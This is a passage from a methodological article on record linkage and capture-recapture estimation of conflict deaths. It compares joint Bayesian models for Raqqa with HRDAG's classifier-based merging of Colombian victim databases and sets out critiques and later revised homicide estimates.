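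In *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to record linkage and population size problems* (2010), Tancredi and Liseo used Italian census data to compare population estimates with and without linkage uncertainty. They matched 34 census records of foreign residents in one block with 45 from a follow-up survey. Estimating the matches and the population together gave an interval of 49 to 65 residents, while fixing the linkage at its single best answer of 29 matches gave 50 to 60. They also simulated pairs of 90-person lists from a population of 100. In one setting, the joint model's 95% intervals contained the true figure 92% of the time, compared with 21% for the intervals with fixed matches. The simulation favoured the joint model because the artificial data came from that model. Still, linkage uncertainty mattered much more for these lists than it did in San Salvador. The lists had only a few coarse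 fields, such as two consonants of the surname.

### Joint estimation in Raqqa

Tancredi, Steorts and Liseo extended the joint approach to lists that contain internal duplicates. They used records of killings in Raqqa up to March 2017, 1,694 from the Violations Documentation Centre and 1,003 from the Syrian Center for Statistics and Research, after leaving out those without a full name. Their model treats every record as a random draw, with replacement, from N victims, and jointly estimates N and which records refer to the same person. The estimate of N is smaller when the same people recur more often.

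On average, the groupings contained about 2,116 people, and the mean estimate of the total was 5,350. The paper plots the estimate's distribution but does not print an interval. The same model gave 24,832 for the Violations Documentation Centre's list alone and 11,116 for the other list alone. Monitoring groups presumably remove duplicates from their own lists, which would inflate these single-list estimates, because under this model few repeats imply a large population. The model gives two records on the same list the same prior chance of matching as two records on different lists, an assumption that Tancredi and colleagues concede is unlikely to be true. Applying the usual two-list formula to their average groupings gives a total of about 3,500.

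They also ran a version that allowed no duplicates within a list, which found 431.5 matches on average and gave a total of 7,507. They describe the lists in this version as random samples without replacement, but under that assumption the total should be about 3,900. Treating all 2,697 records as draws with replacement gives their figure. The gap between 5,350 and 7,507 is therefore a poor measure of how much the linkage affects the estimate.

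In a comment published with the paper, Sadinle objected that its capture-recapture component corresponds to no commonly used model and is too restrictive to be useful. Tancredi and colleagues replied that it reduces to the standard two-list model when neither list has internal duplicates, though the figure of 7,507 does not support this. In *Invited Discussion of "A Unified Framework for De-Duplication and Population Size Estimation"*, Murray (2020) raised a broader worry about joint models. A wrong assumption about how victims get onto a list can change which records the model matches. Linkage averaging prevents this because the estimate does not affect the linkage. Tancredi and colleagues answered that a bad prior on the groupings does harm in either approach.

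Sadinle's approach lets analysts try several estimation models without repeating the linkage, and it lets a small trusted team pass on the groupings without revealing any names. Sadinle proved that the result is the same as that of a proper joint model under certain conditions, chiefly that the estimation model uses only the overlap counts. But the method cannot use other information about the victims, and regional estimates are difficult because it provides no way to assign a victim whose records name different regions.

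### Priors, labels and computing time

Assumptions about the error rate can determine how many people the model finds. Tancredi and colleagues tested their model on 500 synthetic records of 450 people. With a prior centred on a 1% error rate, it found about 447 people. They then kept the centre and overall variance the same, but put more of the uncertainty into the typical error rate of each field and less into differences between people. The model now found 149 people, and 94% of the matched pairs were false. Once a high error rate for a whole field becomes plausible, the model gives little weight to disagreements in that field and merges records of different people. For Raqqa, the team reused settings from synthetic German records. Murray called this a bad idea and asked for a sensitivity analysis on the Syrian data. In their reply, the team cited the tests on synthetic records but added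 no sensitivity analysis for Raqqa.

The prior on groupings can also be too strong. If 500 records are random draws from 1,000 people, the prior mean is 394 distinct people, with a standard deviation of 7, before any names are compared. Treating the population size N as unknown makes the prior much weaker. In one version, the prior mean is 452 and the standard deviation is 137. Tancredi and colleagues point out that Sadinle's prior, which gives every grouping equal weight, is also informative. By their formula, its mean would be little more than 100 people for 500 records. In San Salvador, blocking limited the problem, because 1,314 of the 2,089 records had no candidate match.

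Murray recommends labeling some pairs by hand in every serious application. Reviewers should not know which method proposed a match, should also see near-matches, and should be able to answer "unsure". A random sample of declared matches is enough to estimate precision. If reviewers find 10 false matches among 500, precision is 98%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points. In the two-list case, that margin changes the estimated total by about 1.2%. Recall is harder to measure because the missed matches are among millions of rejected pairs. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) shows how to estimate the share of false links when the truth is unknown, but like the random sample, its method does not measure missed matches.

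With estimates of both rates, an analyst can correct the overlap. If linkage produces 360 matches with perfect precision and 90% recall, the true overlap is 360/0.9, or 400, and the estimate returns to 2,000. Murray suggests applying this correction to every sampled grouping. In a study of linked files by Murray and colleagues, assumptions about the bias from linkage errors mattered more than the spread between sampled groupings. Tancredi and colleagues reply that hand-matching is difficult even for experts, that many conflict records are ambiguous, and that labels can favour one model over another. They also note that HRDAG's extensive labels do not map easily onto the public Syrian data. These are reasons to label carefully, but Tancredi and colleagues offer no other way to check the Raqqa matches.

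Computing time is an easier problem to solve. A faster sampler makes larger files practical, though it doesn't correct a wrong distortion model. In Sadinle's comparison on a 500-record file, a program that models the records directly took 8.4 hours for 30,000 rounds of sampling and needed about 10,000 rounds to settle. Sadinle's method ran the same number of rounds in one hour and settled in fewer than 10. The three Salvadoran lists took 35 seconds for 10,000 rounds. The speed comes from ruling out most pairs in advance, so it carries the risk of missed matches described above. Tancredi and colleagues also point to a distributed sampler that Marchant and co-workers introduced in 2019 and applied to a problem at the US Census Bureau.

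HRDAG has supplied data for this research, but the methods it has described for its own Syrian counts rely on human reviewers or on classifiers trained on the reviewers' labels. Its Colombian project also used a trained classifier. HRDAG can therefore test its matches against human judgement, which the Raqqa study did not do. But the interval it published for deaths in Syrian custody does not account for uncertainty in the linkage.

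## Merging Colombia's victim databases, 2020 to 2026

The 2016 peace agreement between Colombia's government and the FARC guerrillas created a truth commission (CEV) and the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP), a court that hears amnesty petitions from military and FARC officials. From mid-2020 the two bodies worked with HRDAG to merge 112 databases from 44 state institutions, victims' organisations and civil society groups. HRDAG says the databases held 24 million records, nearly sixty times as many as in its 2016 work on deaths in Syrian custody. Some records lacked a national identity number, and typing errors in the numbers were common.

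The project's methodological report, JEP-CEV-HRDAG (2022), covers killings, disappearances, kidnappings, the recruitment of children and forced displacement. The team kept only records of direct victims with a first name, a surname, a department (province) and a year. This left 12,863,977 records, which form about 83 trillion possible pairs. A killing recorded only as "peasant on farm X" was excluded, so that victim counts as unrecorded in the later estimate.

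### One expert's labels

Michelle Dukich, HRDAG's specialist in record linkage, labelled the training data. She worked through batches of 50 to 200 records that had something in common, such as records of people named María who suffered violence in Antioquia in March 2001, or of homicide victims whose surname began with "Lop". She sorted each batch into match groups by comparing names, dates and places together. Each pair of records in a batch counted as matching if both were in the same group and as non-matching otherwise, so a batch of 100 records gave 4,950 labelled pairs. The project obtained 1,082,479 matching and 1,717,201 non-matching pairs in total.

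This uses an expert's time efficiently, but it gives more weight to victims with many records. A person with twenty records contributes 190 matching pairs, while a person with two contributes only one. The success rate over all pairs can therefore be high even when the rate for victims with few records is lower.

In December 2021 five JEP analysts repeated parts of the work, each judging between 185,187 and 409,301 pairs. Four agreed closely with Dukich, with kappas (agreement beyond chance) of 0.968 to 0.975. The fifth had a kappa of 0.763, which the report attributes to a lack of care. Where the analysts and Dukich differed, she had found matches they had missed, and they accepted her decisions. Their acceptance is weaker evidence than the kappas, since they presumably knew her answer by then.

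### Blocking and scoring

As in Syria, a program learned the blocking rules from the labels. One of the 40 final rules selects pairs with the same first surname (Colombians usually have two) and the same date of homicide, so it misses a pair if one list has the date wrong by a day. Another puts each person's surnames and given names in a fixed order and selects pairs whose full names are identical, whatever their dates. The search had to avoid rules that were too broad, such as agreement on first name and first surname alone, which would have produced more than 1.5 billion pairs.

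Together the rules covered 99.7% of the labelled matches and produced 105,734,852 candidate pairs, about one in every 780,000 possible pairs. Software then compared each candidate pair in 116 ways, using 45 fields.

The team fed these comparisons to XGBoost, a program that builds boosted trees like those HRDAG had used for Syria in 2016. Adding up the points from all the trees gives a pair its total, s, and a logistic function turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

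score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The most informative comparison was the edit distance between full names, followed by the overlap between the names' three-letter strings and the number of days between the recorded events.

The team tested the classifier on labelled pairs held back from training. Precision and recall were both above 98%. The scores were well calibrated, so about 70% of the test pairs with a score of 0.7 were matches. But if records from one of Dukich's match groups appeared in both the training and the test data, the test was easier than linking records of people who weren't in the training data.

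### Grouping the records

The software groups the records in two steps, as in HRDAG's 2016 work on Syria. It first links any two records with a score of 0.2 or more, and treats all records connected by these links as one cluster. With a much lower cut-off, weak links would join so many records that the largest cluster would be too big to process. The software then applies hierarchical clustering within each cluster, using 1 − score as the distance between two records. It joins two groups only if the average distance between their records is at most 0.65.

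Suppose that A and B score 0.9, B and C score 0.4, and A and C score 0.1. The links from A to B and from B to C put all three in one cluster. Their distances are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so A and B join first. The average distance from C to this group is

(0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75,

and C stays apart. If A and C had scored 0.3, the average would have been 0.65, and C would have joined them.

An average distance of 0.65 means an average score of 0.35. Two records with that score are merged into one victim, even though the score implies that they more likely describe different people. The true chance of a match may be even lower, because 39% of the labelled pairs were matches and the share among all candidate pairs may be much smaller. If that share were 10%, and the matches and non-matches otherwise resembled the labelled ones, a score of 0.35 would correspond to a chance of about 9%.

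JEP-CEV-HRDAG explains that the team wanted to balance false matches and missed matches, but would accept slightly more false matches because its priority was to identify distinct victims. This reasoning seems backwards, since a false match merges two distinct victims into one.

The team then merged each group into one record, much as in Syria, but needed special rules for people recorded under more than one type of violence. A person recorded as both kidnapped and killed counted under both headings. But 19% of kidnapping victims also appeared as disappeared, and the team counted them only as kidnapped, reasoning that whoever reported a kidnapping knew more about what had happened. Recruitment took priority over kidnapping and disappearance for the same reason.

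### How well the linkage worked

After grouping, the team compared the result with all of Dukich's labels:

| | Same match group | Different match groups |
|---|---|---|
| Dukich: same person | 1,081,765 | 714 (missed matches) |
| Dukich: different people | 962 (false matches) | 1,716,239 |

These figures give a precision and a recall of about 99.9%. They overstate the pipeline's accuracy because they include the pairs used to train the classifier, so the lower figures from the held-back pairs are a better guide. The small number of missed matches does suggest that grouping recovered some of the matches that blocking had left out. The blocking rules had excluded about 0.3% of the labelled matches, or roughly 3,200, but only 714 remained apart at the end. Grouping can join two records that blocking never paired if both resemble a third.

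The labelled pairs are also not a random sample of all pairs. Dukich's batches contained records that already shared a name, a place or some other feature, and some batches were clusters that the pipeline had formed. Those clusters are useful for training because they contain confusing cases, which may make the labelled pairs harder than average. But the test could not include matches whose records looked too different to share a batch. The false match rate is equally hard to project. It was 0.056% of the labelled non-matches. At that rate, every 10 million non-matching candidate pairs would add 5,600 false matches, but the real rate could be higher or lower.

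The team also ran a separate check based on what it knew about the sources. Some organisations build their databases partly from other organisations' data, so a minimum share of the victims on one list should reappear on another.

| Type of violence | Share of victims on this list | Who also appear on this one | Expected minimum | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Forensic institute | Prosecutor's office | 50% | 92% |
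| Displacement | Prosecutor's office | National victims' register | 50% | 75% |
| Recruitment | Reintegration agency | Child welfare institute | 50% | 66% |
| Disappearance | Forensic institute | Centre for Historical Memory | 30% | 64% |
| Kidnapping | País Libre | Centre for Historical Memory | 30% | 64% |

All five overlaps passed. Widespread missed matches would probably have made some of them fail, but false matches would only have raised the overlaps.

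The team then tested blocking more rigorously. An error in preparing the data, such as swapping first names and surnames, could make two records of the same person look so different that the pair would never reach the classifier or Dukich. The team therefore went back to the original fields and gave her a new sample of possible links. She found 3,665 matches, of which blocking had missed 83, or 2.3%, several times the rate for the earlier labels. The team added training pairs of this kind and searched for blocking rules again. The new rules covered all 83, but the team would need another fresh sample to measure how many other matches they still missed.

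### A total that does not add up

The version of the report dated 2 August 2022 gives 12,862,014 individual victims at the end of linkage. That is only 1,963 fewer than the number of records at the start, which cannot be right if 92% of the forensic institute's homicide victims were also on the prosecutor's list. Dukich's labels also imply a larger reduction. A match group of 200 records, the size of her largest standard batches, contains 19,900 pairs, and merging it removes 199 records from the count. Even if every match group were that large, merging her matching pairs alone would remove more than 10,000 records.

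The project's web page, HRDAG's *Colombia*, lists revised versions of the report from 18 August 2022 and 6 March 2025, the second of which corrects small errors. The original report's counts for each type of violence, including 7,752,964 people displaced between 1985 and 2019, are more plausible than its overall total. The team did not estimate how many displaced people were missing from the records, because nearly all the documentation came from one source, the national victims' register.

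### From match groups to homicide totals

The linked data contained 554,369 homicide victims between 1985 and 2018. The team classed 374,567 of them as victims of the armed conflict and 75,752 as victims of other violence. It was unclear which group the remaining 104,050 belonged to, mainly because forensic institutes, police and prosecutors record killings of every kind.

Even the first two groups appear to include some guesses. For certain killings in the prosecutor's database, experts set a probability that the case belonged to the conflict, such as 0.75 for charges of "acts of barbarity" and 0.5 for general crimes against life. The software used these probabilities to randomly classify each case once, and the result was used in later steps as if it were known.

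The team used imputation for the unclear cases and other missing details, including the victim's age and the armed group responsible. A neural network first processed the original text of each record, which might describe the weapon or the exact place of the killing, and turned it into inputs for the imputation model. The model then filled each gap with a value from a similar record. The team repeated this ten times, with slightly different results.

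On average, the model assigned 76,099 of the unclear killings to the conflict, or 73%. Among victims whose status was already settled, the share was 83%. Applying that share to the unclear killings would have assigned about 10,000 more of them to the conflict.

The team used multiple systems estimation to estimate the total number of victims. According to HRDAG's *Analyzing patterns of violence in Colombia using more than 100 databases*, it did this with latent class models, which allow for hidden groups of victims with different chances of being recorded.

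| Conflict-related homicides, 1985–2018 | Victims | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as conflict-related before imputation | 374,567 | none |
| Documented, after imputation | 450,666 | 436,747 to 464,585 |
| Estimated total | 813,707 | 777,852 to 852,756 |

The interval for the total reflects both the uncertainty of each estimate and the differences between the ten imputed datasets. All ten start from the same match groups, however, so uncertainty about linkage does not affect the width of the interval. Linkage averaging, the method Sadinle used for San Salvador, would also have required many versions of the match groups. By a rough calculation with the two-list formula, if linkage missed 2% of the matches between lists and made no false ones, an estimate of 813,707 would be about 16,000 too high. The published interval extends nearly 40,000 on either side, so an error of that size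 would be noticeable but well within the interval. The Colombian models use more lists, so the effect could differ.

### Public data and a correction

DANE, Colombia's statistics office, published the project's data in June 2023. The files cover homicide, disappearance, kidnapping and child recruitment, and HRDAG also distributes them under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use. They include the imputed datasets and show which sources recorded each victim, so other researchers can repeat the estimates or try different models. HRDAG released verdata, an R package that helps users combine the ten datasets correctly. Because the files are anonymised, nobody outside the project can repeat the linkage or check a sample of the match groups.

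Gargiulo, Amado and colleagues (2025) describe the first known error in the data in *Actualización de los datos del proyecto conjunto JEP-CEV-HRDAG*. A state body with access to the original databases found that one source had contributed indirect victims, whom the project had meant to exclude. HRDAG reviewed all the original databases and issued a second version of the data. According to HRDAG, the correction changes the estimates of overall underreporting for homicides and disappearances, but not the results for kidnapping and child recruitment or the share of violence attributed to each armed group. HRDAG recommends the second version for new research and keeps the first available for anyone who wants to reproduce the 2022 report.

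This was a selection error, and better matching would not have prevented it. Like a missed match, though, it can inflate an estimate, because a person who is on one list by mistake and on no other reduces the proportion of victims that the lists share.

### A lower estimate in 2026

HRDAG's *Counting Conflict-Related Homicides in Colombia from 1985–2018* (2026) presents a new estimate that HRDAG statistician Maria Gargiulo and her colleagues published in the journal *Demography*. They estimate that there were between 565,200 and 639,900 conflict-related homicides. The estimate covers the same years as the 2022 report, but the top of the new range is almost 138,000 below the bottom of the old one.

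Most of the fall seems to be in the number of unrecorded victims. HRDAG describes the new estimate as more than 30% above the number of known victims, while the 2022 estimate was 81% above the documented count after imputation. Removing indirect victims may explain part of the change, and different estimation choices may explain the rest. New linkage is a less likely cause, because Gargiulo's account of the matching describes the joint project's classifier and its comparisons of 45 fields. HRDAG's later estimate falls outside the 2022 interval.

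The *Demography* study is also meant to teach the method to other statisticians. Its preprint, *From disparate lists to population estimates*, describes three gaps in conflict data: missing identifiers, missing details about known victims, and victims whom nobody recorded. It includes a simulation study to show that researchers can use linkage, imputation and multiple systems estimation together.

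HRDAG and the International Truth and Justice Project are meanwhile linking records from Sri Lanka to build a database of the dead and disappeared. Their sources are survivor testimony, newspaper archives, memorial websites, legal filings and handwritten records kept by diaspora organisations. In HRDAG's *The Names that Don't Match* (2026), an analyst describes more than eight years of work that includes deciding which records refer to the same person.
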